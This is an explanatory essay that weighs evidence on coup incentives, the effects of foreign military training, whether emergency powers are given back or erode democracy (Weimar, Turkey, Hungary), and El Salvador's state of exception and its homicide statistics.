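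Extending the earlier example shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose the general, with his original army of 2, could keep half his benefit, or 0.15, by standing aside and letting the enemy win. Against an enemy of strength 4, fighting for the ruler is worth only 0.10 to him, so he stands aside. He still stages a coup if the enemy's strength is below 1.67. He is now loyal only if it is between 1.67 and 2, and he abandons the ruler if it is higher. Before, he was loyal against any enemy stronger than 1.67.

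If the enemy would kill him or destroy his whole class, he gains nothing by standing aside, and the original result holds again. Paine similarly concludes that only radical movements that threaten everyone in the regime's elite make a competent army loyal, so dictators have good reason to favour competence only in narrow circumstances. How the enemy would treat the army after winning can matter more than the enemy's strength. When Severus marched on Rome, the Praetorians had the option of standing aside and took it. Egypt's president Hosni Mubarak tried to keep his officers loyal by letting the army run profitable businesses, but when mass protests broke out in 2011, the army let him fall and took over the government.

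Two other models concern whether soldiers can trust a government's promises of pay. According to McMahon and Slantchev, the economists Timothy Besley and James Robinson (2010) assume that a ruler cannot credibly promise to pay soldiers enough to keep a full-sized army loyal, because groups in society are fighting over public money. The ruler therefore keeps the army small. Daron Acemoglu, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni (2008) study countries moving from autocracy to democracy. A new democracy has less need for a well-paid army to repress its citizens, so soldiers expect it to cut their pay and may stage a coup first. McMahon and Slantchev reply that the new government would still have a reason to keep paying the army, because it cannot dissolve it immediately.

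In McMahon and Slantchev's own model, the general already has his resources when he decides whether to stage a coup, and no promise is involved. Secure pay and pensions should help prevent coups that come from broken promises, but better intelligence would do more if coups come from misjudged threats. In that case, a government that gives its officers everything they ask for could bring on the coup it was trying to prevent.

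### Does foreign training cause coups?

These models are hard to test directly because nobody records what generals privately think about the enemy. Foreign military training offers a partial test, since it makes officers more competent without their government building up the army itself. In the first example, raising θ from 1 to 1.5 with everything else unchanged moves the switch from 1.67 to 3.75, so the general would now rebel when facing some enemies that used to keep him loyal. The ruler could undo this by cutting his resources by a third, but only if she knew how much the training had changed him.

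Savage and Caverley's *When human capital threatens the Capitol* (2017) examines US training of foreign officers in 189 countries from 1970 to 2009. It focuses on International Military Education and Training (IMET), a programme that includes lessons on human rights and civilian control of the army, but also covers a newer counterterrorism fellowship. Caverley's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem*, in The Nation, counts 110 coup attempts in 4,101 country-years without US training, or 2.7%. (A country-year is one country observed for one year.) The rate was 5.3% in country-years that followed some training, according to Savage and Caverley's *Training the Man on Horseback* (War on the Rocks, 2017).

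Trained and untrained countries differ in many other ways, so Savage and Caverley also adjusted for factors including wealth, civil war, military spending and the time since the last coup. In Trinity College Dublin's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* (2017), they report that the risk of a coup attempt in an average country still doubled with training, from about 1% to 2% a year, or roughly one extra attempt per country per century. Training would reduce net risk only if it prevented more harm than those extra attempts caused. The study does not measure how well the trained armies fought.

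Savage and Caverley think training is more dangerous than other aid because a government cannot take back the skills and prestige that officers gain from it. If a foreign ally pays for weapons, the government can spend the money it saves on protecting itself from its officers. Other aid had no clear link to coups in their data. They mention that Saddam Hussein gladly accepted advanced weapons during the war with Iran but refused to send soldiers abroad for the training that went with them.

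The political scientist Naunihal Singh has argued that coups also depend less on firepower than on persuading other soldiers that the plotters have already won. Training can help plotters do this. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's coup in 2012, had studied English in Texas and intelligence in Arizona, worked with the marines in Virginia and trained as an infantry officer in Georgia. Back in Mali, he taught English on his base, where he became known to the soldiers he later led in the mutiny. He also wore an unauthorized US Marine Corps badge. In Guinea in 2008, four officers who had trained in Germany spoke German while planning a coup so that others would not understand them.

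American instructors teach foreign officers to respect civilian rule. But Savage and Caverley argue that the officers are more receptive to the lesson that soldiers are a profession with an identity separate from their government. An officer who learns this and returns to a country with a corrupt government may conclude that the army would run the country better.

The most obvious objection is that the US may send instructors to countries where a coup is already likely, or train ambitious officers who would have led one anyway. Savage and Caverley reply in War on the Rocks that US policy is to reduce training after a coup, when the risk of another is highest. This would tend to hide a link between training and coups. The US also sets a quota for each country, so a country doesn't get more places because it has more talented officers. These are good replies to the two simplest versions of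 the objection, but they do not rule out that Washington sends more trainers where it expects trouble for reasons that no dataset records.

### The case against the link

Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, think the evidence is too thin to support a general claim that US training leads to coups. Savage and Caverley studied two of about 34 US programmes. The Network for Strategic Analysis, a Canadian research network, puts IMET at only 14% of US spending on foreign military training and 11% of the people trained. Seymour and McLauchlin found no relationship between training and coups across all the programmes, or even across those most like IMET. They also cite a RAND Corporation analysis that cast doubt on the link in Africa, and a dissertation by Renanah Miles Joyce that found that US training there reduced military involvement in politics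 on average.

They also argue that so many officers train abroad that almost any coup will include some. The men behind Mali's 2020 coup had between them studied or trained with American, German, French and Russian forces. Lists of plotters who trained abroad therefore prove very little without a comparison with trained officers who never rebelled.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as training. According to The World (2022), the broader dataset covers more than 2.3 million trainees from 1999 to 2016, but only 971,054 without the country-wide programmes in Afghanistan and Iraq. Many of the other activities last a few days. A short course for a private is unlikely to turn anyone into a coup leader, so the average effect across all trainees could be close to zero even if a year at an American staff college were dangerous. The broader data also cover only 18 years, compared with Savage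 and Caverley's 40, which matters because coups are rare. But these points don't explain the sceptics' best evidence, which is that the programmes most like IMET also showed no relationship.

In a later encyclopedia article, *Foreign Military Training and Coups d'État*, Savage himself called the results of this research mixed, partly because most studies did not account for differences between donors. The doubling of coup risk is best read as a plausible finding about one kind of officer training, rather than a good estimate of the effect of foreign training in general.

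### What soldiers learn

Scharpf and Savage (2025), in *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, analysed 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the US trained Latin American soldiers during the Cold War. After the Cuban Revolution, the US spread training in counterinsurgency, or fighting rebels inside one's own country. These courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses in conventional warfare stabilized civilian control.

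This result matters because both kinds of course make an army more capable. An officer who has learned to watch villages, gather intelligence on civilians and find hidden opponents can use those skills on the government's critics, whereas training to fight a foreign tank division is of little use against a parliament. The distinction is similar to the one between submarines and infantry in McMahon and Slantchev's discussion, but it concerns what soldiers know. It may also help explain the conflicting results on coups, since studies that count trainees don't separate the two kinds of course.

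Scharpf and Savage also complain that researchers focus too much on coups and overlook quieter ways soldiers gain power. Martin and Romero (2024), in *The (Unintended?) Effects of US Military Training During the Cold War*, found one of these in 18 Latin American countries. For every 100 additional officers trained at the School of the Americas over five years, a country's score on a standard democracy index was about 0.2 points lower. Repression increased gradually and strikes and demonstrations became less common, but graduates did not usually seize power as soon as they returned home.

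They then compared areas within countries. During Argentina's military dictatorship, having a graduate of the school in command of a military zone raised the likelihood of reported forced disappearances by 33 percentage points. Brigades in Colombia showed a similar pattern. Graduates did not carry out more operations against the guerrillas in either country. If these estimates are right, the training increased the abuse of civilians without adding protection, at least of the kind the study could measure.

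Romero and Martin's newer version of the work, *Soft Training, Hard Repression*, reaches the same conclusion using differences in where the armies assigned trained commanders. It also examines the school's declassified manuals, which contained no explicit instruction to target civilians but blurred the line between fighting insurgents and controlling the population. Latin Americans in the age groups most exposed to the school's graduates later trusted their armies less and supported democracy more. Martin and Romero's earlier version presents this as a positive long-term effect, though people had to suffer more repression to acquire these views.

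### Coups in the middle of a war

West Africa is a difficult case for the idea that known, serious threats keep armies loyal. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) cite Mali's 2012 coup to show that a government's enemies remain after it falls, because the new rulers still had to fight the Tuareg rebels who had troubled the old ones. But the visible war with those rebels did not deter Sanogo and his soldiers from staging the coup.

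*African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* (Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes, 2026) describes how Benin built up a special forces unit to fight jihadists moving south from Burkina Faso. On 7 December 2025, members of that unit seized the national television station, tried to detain President Patrice Talon and took senior officers hostage. Officers from combat-hardened or elite units had already led successful coups in Mali in 2020 and 2021, Guinea in 2021, Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes blame the way the best units gained equipment, prestige and confidence while defence ministries and the rest of the army stayed weak.

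McMahon and Slantchev's model assumes that the army has the same chance against the enemy whoever is in power, which leaves out a motive that several of these plotters gave. The plotters in Benin complained that the government was neglecting soldiers at the front, and officers in Burkina Faso acted amid frustration over the war. A general who believes he would fight the war better than the government will expect a coup to improve his chance of surviving it. In the first example, suppose seizing power would let him double his army from 2 to 4 against an enemy of 4. A coup would then be worth 0.13 to him and loyalty 0.10, so he would rebel. A grave threat keeps an army loyal only if the soldiers think the government is handling it tolerably well.

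The West African evidence has the weakness Seymour and McLauchlin pointed out, because a list of elite units that rebelled leaves out those that did not. They mention neighbouring Chad, where foreign training of elite forces may have helped protect an authoritarian government from coups. Other forces can stop an elite unit that does rebel. Benin's coup collapsed within hours because loyal troops resisted, Nigeria sent aircraft to bomb the plotters, and the regional bloc ECOWAS intervened quickly.

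Outside troops can therefore protect a government without making its own officers stronger. *US Military Deployments and the Risk of Coup d'État* argues that American forces stationed abroad make coup attempts less likely, partly by supporting the host government and its security forces. The host government then has less to fear from its own army, but it depends on foreign troops that it does not command and that may leave when the government that sent them loses interest.

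## Do emergency powers save lives, and are they given back?

By declaring a state of emergency, a government can become much stronger without adding soldiers. During the emergency, it may use powers that the law normally denies it. Nine out of ten modern constitutions provide for states of emergency, according to *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022). At least 137 countries declared one between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments did so in the spring of 2020, during the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic.

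A legal state of emergency usually moves power from parliament and the courts to the executive, meaning the president or prime minister and the ministers, and takes away some of citizens' rights. Depending on the constitution, the executive may be able to rule by decree, dissolve parliament, ban gatherings, censor the press, or seize boats and trucks for a rescue. Emergency clauses also tend to specify who can declare an emergency, who must agree, and which events justify it.

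These powers are easiest to defend if they are temporary. Suppose an emergency power prevents 10 units of harm during a year of crisis, but adds 2 units of expected harm from the government every year it stays in force. Giving the power up after one year lowers net risk by 8 units, but keeping it for more than five years raises net risk, even though the power worked during the crisis.

### Rome and Weimar

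In the early Roman Republic, two consuls led the state jointly for a year at a time. When a danger seemed too great for them, one consul named a dictator, usually at the senate's request. The dictator could command everyone, including the consuls, but had to step down when he finished his task, or after six months at the latest. In the most famous story, which the historian Livy told more than four centuries after the event, Cincinnatus left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a surrounded Roman army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

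Dozens of dictators followed the rule over about three centuries. This record is less impressive than it looks, because Livy's early stories are partly legend and many dictators had only a small job, such as holding an election while the consuls were away. But Roman custom did make the power hard to keep. A consul normally named someone else as dictator, so he gained little by exaggerating the danger. The other officials stayed in office, and the soldiers were citizens who expected to go home. Few of these conditions still held in 82 BC, when the general Sulla won a civil war with an army loyal to him and became dictator without a time limit. Sulla eventually resigned anyway, but Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life in 44 BC, never gave up the office.

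Germany's 1919 Weimar constitution set no time limit on emergency powers. Article 48 allowed the president to take the measures needed to restore public order when it was in serious danger, to use the army, and to suspend seven basic rights. The main check was that the parliament, the Reichstag, could demand that the president revoke any such measure, but another article allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag.

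Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 more than a hundred times, against uprisings and later against the collapse of the currency. During Hitler's attempted coup in Munich in November 1923, Ebert handed executive power to the head of the army, General Hans von Seeckt, who gave it back early the next year. The republic survived, possibly because of these powers.

Ebert's successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used the article to get round parliament. When the Reichstag rejected the government's budget plans in July 1930, Hindenburg imposed them by decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, so he dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version. In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. By 1932 emergency decrees outnumbered ordinary laws by more than ten to one. After a fire in the Reichstag building in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree for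 Hitler's new government that suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and that stayed in force until 1945.

Article 48 allowed governments to manage without a majority in the Reichstag, which gave the parties less reason to form one. It also let Hitler destroy the other parties' freedom with a legal tool that his predecessors had made routine. But the article did not cause the Depression or make millions of people vote for the Nazis, and by 1930 the Reichstag could rarely form a majority for anything.

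### The ratchet claim

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government, that government never fully gives up the power it gains in a crisis. On his account, it expands quickly when a war or depression begins and shrinks afterward, but stays larger than it would have been without the crisis. The next crisis then begins with a larger government.

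Higgs cared more about what a government has the authority to do than about how much it spends. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for use in the First World War, and President Franklin Roosevelt relied on it in peacetime to close the country's banks in 1933. Higgs also thought that people get used to powers that seemed outrageous before a crisis, and that officials and businesses that benefit from the new arrangements defend them.

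Testing the claim requires a guess about what would have happened without the crisis. Government grew in most rich countries during the twentieth century, so a larger state after a war is not enough to confirm a ratchet. A researcher would have to forecast the government's powers from the years before the crisis, or from similar countries that had no crisis, and check whether its actual powers ended up above the forecast. A single country that clearly ended up at or below the forecast would show that "never" is wrong. If countries in a fair sample of crises ended up below the forecast about as often as above it, that would refute the weaker claim that crises usually leave governments with more power.

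Whether power was given back also depends on what is counted. The US government took over the railways in 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920, but the law that returned them also gave federal regulators more authority over fares and mergers. The return looks complete if only ownership is counted, but not if regulation is counted too. A crisis produces so many new rules that anyone who expects governments to keep emergency powers can nearly always find a rule that survived. Some rules survive because they proved useful, and keeping those need not raise net risk.

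Emergency powers are sometimes given back. Early Roman dictators gave theirs up, as far as the record can be trusted, and Seeckt returned executive power in 1924. Holding on to such powers is therefore best treated as a tendency, and the question is how strong it is.

### Do emergencies make democracies erode?

The best-known statistical evidence is Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, gives a figure of 75% for the same number of countries and the same years.

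Lührmann and Rooney described their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy with data from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts. The data contained 54 cases of autocratization, meaning a substantial decline in how democratic a country is. Lührmann and Rooney combined this data with two sources on declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality.

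A 75% increase may still leave the risk small. If 2 in 100 democracies started to erode in an ordinary year, 3.5 in 100 would do so during an emergency. The danger is greater once a decline has begun. Lührmann and Rooney reported that when an emergency coincided with a significant decline, democracy went on to collapse in 86% of cases.

The main difficulty is that a crisis can cause both the emergency and the decline. A coup attempt may lead the government to declare an emergency, and may also frighten voters into supporting a strongman. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 country-years are years of crisis. Democracies start to erode in 1% of calm years and 3% of crisis years, whether or not there is an emergency. Governments declare an emergency in 10% of calm years and 50% of crisis years. Erosion then begins in 2.1% of the years with an emergency and 1.2% of the years without one. Democracies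 would look about 70% more likely to erode under an emergency, but only because emergencies are more common in crisis years.

Adjusting for wealth and inequality doesn't remove this problem, because a rich, equal country can also suffer a war or a wave of terrorism. The decline of democracy may also come before the emergency, because a leader who is already dismantling democracy has good reason to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney know this, since their earlier title calls emergencies "a symptom and accelerator" of autocratization, and they wrote in Good Authority that the two "coincide".

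They also give reasons to think that some of the effect is real. An emergency lets a leader take extra power while appearing to follow the constitution, which makes a mass uprising or foreign intervention less likely than after a military coup. It also lets him argue that he shouldn't have to bother with legislative limits while the country is under attack. These are good reasons to expect an effect, but they don't help decide whether it is closer to 75% or 10%.

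### More emergency power, more disaster deaths

An increased risk to democracy might be worth accepting if emergency powers saved many lives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested whether they do by studying natural disasters, because a government can't cause an earthquake to justify declaring an emergency. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Each observation covers one country in a year when at least one disaster affected 0.1% or more of its people.

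They scored the emergency clauses of each constitution on six features. Three concern how easily the executive can declare an emergency: who declares it, who must consent, and on what grounds. The other three concern the powers the executive gains: dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, and restricting property and the media. Then they compared deaths across countries, adjusting for the number of people the disasters had affected, income, population, form of government and several other factors.

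Countries whose constitutions grant more emergency powers had more deaths in disasters, although these powers are meant to save lives. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the link. How easily a government could declare an emergency had no clear link to deaths in the main results, but it was associated with more deaths in some kinds of disaster, such as floods and earthquakes. In serious disasters, governments with more emergency powers also committed more abuses against people's physical safety, such as torture and political imprisonment.

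Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that governments misuse emergency powers. They argue that governments able to censor the press or arrest critics use disasters to pursue their own aims instead of rescuing people, and may obstruct private relief efforts. They recommend that constitutions limit how far a government can suspend rights in an emergency.

One of their own results makes this explanation less certain. The link between emergency powers and deaths was about the same whether or not the government declared an emergency. If misuse of the powers caused the deaths, most of the harm should occur when a government is using them. Bjørnskov and Voigt point out that their estimate of a declaration's effect is imprecise, so they may have missed a real difference. But the pattern would also fit if generous emergency clauses were only a sign of other problems that cause deaths. Countries with a history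 of arbitrary government may write such clauses and also have worse hospitals, badly enforced building codes and officials who are afraid to report bad news.

Bjørnskov and Voigt checked whether countries that suffer more from disasters write more generous clauses, and found no such pattern. That addresses one rival explanation, but not the possibility that badly governed countries write more generous clauses. The count of people affected is also a problem. If a government misses some of the survivors, the share of affected people who died will look larger than it was, and the quality of these counts probably varies with the quality of the government.

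The result is therefore weak evidence that emergency powers kill people, but better evidence against the assumption that they save lives, since no benefit appears across two decades of disasters. In 2020, Maerz and colleagues similarly found no sign that violations of democratic standards had improved public health during the pandemic.

Neither finding covers every emergency power. An emergency makes it easier both to order people out of the path of a flood and to arrest a journalist who reports on it, but only the evacuation order has an obvious way of saving lives. Disasters also differ from terrorists and gang members, who act deliberately and hide from the police. The most striking claims for emergency powers concern crime, above all in El Salvador.

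### When governments break the emergency rules

Governments do not always obey constitutional limits on emergency powers. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined 853 emergency declarations and identified 115 of them, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break their own constitutions. Surprisingly, emergencies were also more often unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them, possibly because each extra requirement is another rule that a government in a hurry can break.

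The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. A stronger rule of law and more permissive emergency clauses were also associated with a higher risk of unlawful behaviour. The finding on permissive clauses counts against the idea that governments break the rules mainly because the rules are too strict. Perhaps judges and lawyers in countries with a strong rule of law are better at noticing violations, or perhaps democratic leaders in 2020 felt sure the public would forgive them.

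Unlawfulness is a poor measure of harm. A government may harmlessly break the law by asking for parliament's approval a few days late, whereas Hindenburg's decrees, which mostly had a legal basis in Article 48, helped to end German democracy.

### From emergency powers to permanent ones

Case studies can follow the order of events, which country-level statistics tend to blur. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* compares South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. Each had been a democracy for at least 15 years before its democracy began to decline. The institute found that emergencies sped up the decline through formal emergency powers, ordinary laws that worked like them, and talk of emergency that made drastic measures seem urgent.

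Turkey fits the ratchet claim best. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared an emergency. According to Lührmann and Rooney's article in Good Authority, his government jailed more than 40,000 people accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups. While the emergency was still in force, Turkey adopted a new constitutional system that gave the president sweeping authority to govern by decree. The emergency ended in 2018, but by then Erdoğan hardly needed it, so it would be misleading to count its end as power given back.

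In Venezuela, President Hugo Chávez got similar authority without a formal emergency. In 2000 the legislature temporarily let him make laws by decree, and he issued 49. India is a partial counterexample. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in the 1970s and amended the constitution to limit the courts' power to review it, but India later reversed that amendment. Decades later, Narendra Modi's government used emergency measures and a constitutional change to end Jammu and Kashmir's autonomy.

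The Israel Democracy Institute cautions that democracies can decline without any emergency, and that many have gone through emergencies without breaking down. Because the institute chose only countries that had declined, its comparison can show how emergencies contribute to a decline, but not how often they do.

### One night in Seoul

South Korea is the institute's most doubtful case, because V-Dem still classifies it as a democracy. On the evening of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, an emergency in which the army takes over some civilian government functions. An order banned political activity, and Yoon's side told soldiers to seize the National Assembly and election commission buildings. If the soldiers had succeeded, only the president could have ended martial law.

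Crowds gathered outside the Assembly, parliamentary staff worked to keep it open, and some of the soldiers and police hesitated. Enough legislators got inside to hold a vote, and all 190 present voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn and later lost his office.

No invasion or disaster was under way, so the attempt had no visible benefit to set against its danger. It failed partly because of a legal difference from Weimar. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all legislators demands it, and it gives the president no power to dissolve the Assembly. But the rule could help only if legislators could vote, and that depended on people in the street and on soldiers who did not carry out their orders with much force. If the units had been more eager or had arrived an hour earlier, the constitution might not have saved the Assembly.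 The Israel Democracy Institute thought it was too early to judge the full consequences.

### Which of Hungary's emergencies ended?

Hungary has had several emergency regimes, sometimes at the same time, and accounts of how they ended are easy to confuse. Parliament first allowed Viktor Orbán's government to rule by decree in March 2020, because of the pandemic. In 2022 the government replaced that regime with a new one, citing the war in Ukraine. A separate "state of crisis due to mass migration" ran alongside both, as Human Rights Watch's *Hungary new government needs to restore rule of law* (2026) explains. The dates in the table come mainly from the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026), published in July.

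| Emergency | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| State of danger (pandemic) | 2020 | Replaced in May 2022 |
| State of danger (war in Ukraine) | 25 May 2022 | Expired on 13 May 2026 |
| Migration crisis | 10 March 2016 | Still in force, extended to 31 December 2026 |

Many of the wartime decrees had little to do with the war. The European Commission lists one that stopped banks from removing cash machines and another that gave the justice minister access to all the files of a criminal investigation into a youth detention centre. In February 2026 a decree ordered courts to drop towns' lawsuits challenging a levy. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), a human rights group, saw this as typical of a government that could remove ordinary disputes from the courts at will.

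The formal checks did little while Orbán was strong. The government needed parliament's permission to extend the emergency, but his party had a two-thirds majority there. The Constitutional Court considered 24 cases about emergency measures in 2025 and decided none on the merits. It rejected nine on formal grounds and dropped the other 15 because the government had already repealed the challenged rule. On 6 May 2026, the court annulled the parts of the February decree that concerned the lawsuits. By then Orbán had lost an election, and nobody can tell from one ruling whether the judges would have done the same if he had won.

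In that election, held on 12 April, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats (Wahl 2026, *Hungary*), and Orbán conceded after 16 years in power. Voters could still remove him after six years of rule by decree. This is strong evidence against the idea that long emergencies always end in lock-in, though voters in a country with a more thoroughly rigged system might not have had the chance.

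Magyar asked Orbán's outgoing government to extend the state of danger until 31 May, according to Telex's *After six years, special legal order ends in Hungary* (2026). At least 160 emergency decrees were still in force, all of which would have lapsed overnight. The government refused. A leader who has kept emergency powers for years may lose interest in them when they are about to pass to an opponent.

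The new parliament used its first sitting, on 9 May, to turn emergency decrees into ordinary law, and the state of danger expired four days later. Magyar called this a return to "normality" (Horvath and Blackburn, 2026, *Hungary's Orbán-era wartime state of emergency ended, PM Péter Magyar says*). The surviving measures include a cap on fuel prices and a pause in loan payments for some farmers. DLA Piper's *Regulatory updates from Hungary* (2026) also mentions simpler administrative procedures and rules on energy supply. Orbán's majority had already turned other batches of decrees into ordinary law in 2025.

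Many of the measures survived, which supports the ratchet claim if one counts measures, but the government lost its most dangerous power, the authority to override parliament by decree. A measure such as a fuel price cap may be bad policy without making a takeover any easier.

The new government has kept other ways to act quickly. In June, parliament raised the limit on bills passed under its fastest procedure from four to ten per half-year, until the end of 2026. In July, it amended the constitution to remove the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's side had appointed. Orbán called this tyranny, while Magyar said it returned to Hungarians what the old regime had tried to take from them, according to ABC News' *Hungary’s president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026). The same amendment limited members of parliament to 12 years in office and restored powers to the Constitutional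 Court, so it constrained the new majority as well as its opponents.

The migration emergency continued after May. It was due to expire on 7 September, but Magyar's government extended it to 31 December. It allows police to summarily remove people they catch entering or staying illegally, including asylum seekers, according to Népszava's *Kifogásolja az ENSZ menekültügyi főbiztossága, amiért a kormány meghosszabbította a menekültügyi válsághelyzetet* (2026). Magyar argued that even a small change in the law could open gaps in Europe's borders. infoGyőr's *Magyar Péter* (2026) reports that he cited the Spanish territory of Ceuta, where tens of thousands of people had tried to cross from Morocco in a single day after a court ruling. Human Rights Watch objects in *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) that the conditions that could justify the emergency do not exist in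 Hungary.

Hungary's state of danger expired on 13 May 2026, and the emergency that Magyar extended in September is a different one. EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026), published on 19 November, gives the impression that both are over, but the ending it describes is the May expiry, which it takes from the European Commission's July report.

Pressure to end the migration emergency comes largely from the EU, which fines Hungary €1 million a day over its treatment of asylum seekers. Just before the extension, the two sides were exploring whether Hungary could escape the fine by letting two temporary migration laws lapse without softening its border policy, according to Euronews' *Expiring migration laws could be key to unlocking Hungary's EU fines* (2026). Experts doubted that this would satisfy the EU's court. Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to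 lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026) reports that by 2 December a member of parliament from Magyar's party expected a deal soon, though Magyar still wanted strict border controls. If his government writes the same police powers into permanent law, the emergency could end on 31 December without changing much for asylum seekers at the border.

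## What has El Salvador gained and lost under its state of exception?

The harm El Salvador's government prevented and the harm it did can both be roughly measured. On 26 March 2022, street gangs killed 62 people, the most on any day in over three decades. The next day, at President Nayib Bukele's request, the legislature declared a state of exception, or state of emergency. Security forces could then arrest people without a warrant. According to Amnesty International's *"Security" Without Rights* (2026), the decree suspended freedom of association, the privacy of communications, the right to a lawyer from the moment of arrest, and the requirement to bring prisoners before a judge within 72 hours. Police can now hold people for up to 15 days without outside contact.

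The legislature has renewed the emergency about every 30 days since. It passed the 55th extension in September 2026 with 57 votes, according to News Millenium's *Asamblea Legislativa aprueba prórroga del régimen de excepción* (2026). Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports a 57th extension, which runs until 27 December.

### Most of the fall came before the emergency

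| Year | Killings | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6,656 | 103.0 |
| 2016 | 5,280 | 81.0 |
| 2017 | 3,962 | 60.2 |
| 2018 | 3,346 | 50.4 |
| 2019 | 2,398 | 35.8 |
| 2020 | 1,341 | 21.2 |
| 2021 | 1,147 | 18.1 |
| 2022 | 496 | 7.8 |
| 2023 | 154 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 114 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 82 | 1.3 |

The figures up to 2024 are police data collected by Galdamez (2025) in *El Salvador Homicide Rate in 2025*. The security minister announced the last figure in January 2026, as reported in the Bangkok Post's *War on gangs has lowered homicide rate, govt says* (2026). The government puts the 2015 rate slightly higher, at 106.3.

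Yearly killings fell by 6,574 between 2015 and 2025. Half of that drop had happened by 2018, before Bukele took office in June 2019, and 84% by 2021, before the emergency. But killings fell faster in proportion during the emergency, by 93% in the four years after 2021, compared with 83% in the six years to 2021. The monthly police count also dropped sharply, from 76 killings in February 2022 and 165 in March, when the gangs attacked, to 23 in April.

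### Truces and missing bodies

The 2015 peak followed the collapse of a truce. In 2012, the government had agreed to move some gang members to lower-security prisons and give them special visits if the gangs killed fewer people (Katz, Hedberg and Amaya, 2016, *Gang truce for violence prevention, El Salvador*). Killings dropped from 4,371 in 2011 to 2,513 in 2013. The study credited the truce with saving about 5,500 lives, according to CaribMagPlus' *Did El Salvador's Gang Truce Lead to More Violence?*, but did not cover what happened after the truce.

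Bukele's government may have made a similar deal. In December 2021, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two of his officials, accusing them of arranging secret meetings with jailed gang leaders to negotiate a truce. During the crackdown, Crisis Group reported that gangs threatened to hit back harder unless the government returned to dialogue, which is consistent with an earlier deal but doesn't prove there was one.

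If there was a truce, Bukele's policing deserves less credit for the low number of killings in 2020 and 2021. But those years would also be too favourable a guide to what would have happened without the emergency, because killings might have surged again once the truce broke down, as they had by 2015. A truce would therefore strengthen the case for the emergency.

The way police count deaths also makes the government's record look better. Since 2019, they have left suspected gang members killed by security forces and bodies found in clandestine graves out of the official total. Stanford's *2023 El Salvador Bulletin* (2023) cites about 105 such killings by security forces in 2022. For 2023, El Salvador INFO adds 38 uncounted deaths, which raises the homicide rate from 2.4 to 3.0 per 100,000, still the lowest in Latin America. ABC News' *El Salvador closes 2024 with a record low number of homicides*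 reports five more police shootings of suspected gang members in 2024.

These omissions are too small to explain the fall, and some make the years before the emergency look safer than they were. Forensic records that Renteria reported on for Reuters list 207 bodies from mass graves between June 2019 and February 2022, while the attorney general's office counted 158 over a slightly longer period. Official statistics, surveys and experts all indicate that security improved substantially, according to Inter-American Dialogue's *El Salvador* (2025).

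### What the emergency itself did

*Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy* (Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed causal study, compares the country with a "synthetic El Salvador", a weighted average of Guatemala (74%), Honduras (16%) and Mexico (10%) whose homicide rate had roughly matched El Salvador's since 2019. After the crackdown, the synthetic rate stayed near 5 killings per 100,000 people each quarter, while the real rate fell from 5.2 to 1.0 in one quarter and then went lower. The real rate was about 80% below the synthetic one, a difference of about four killings per 100,000 people each quarter.

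They then repeated the exercise for six other countries, pretending that each had launched the crackdown. None diverged from its synthetic version nearly as much as El Salvador did. This test is fairly weak, though, because with only seven countries, El Salvador would come first one time in seven by chance.

Their comparison of El Salvador's provinces with those of Honduras gave a smaller effect. They report a 48% reduction, but they read that percentage directly off a logarithmic scale. Converting it properly gives about 38%. The same comparison in ordinary units gives about 55%. Even 38% is a large effect for one policy.

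Santos and colleagues attribute about half of the 48% reduction to mass arrests, but say they can't establish that the link is causal. Street robbery fell by 29%, while assault, car theft and other theft did not measurably change. This is roughly what one would expect if the crackdown worked by taking gang members off the streets. Santos and colleagues doubt that other countries could easily copy the crackdown, partly because Salvadoran gang members often had tattoos that identified them.

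Paradela-López and Antón (2026), in *Has the iron fist against criminal gangs really worked in El Salvador?*, looked for sudden breaks in the homicide rate when Bukele's tough policies began. They attribute a drop of about 45 killings per 100,000 people to his 2019 security plan and the 2022 emergency together, almost three quarters of the fall over the period they analysed. In an earlier version (2024), they calculated that the same drop made up almost 90% of the fall. This kind of study has trouble separating a policy's effect from that of anything else that began around the same time, such as a secret truce.

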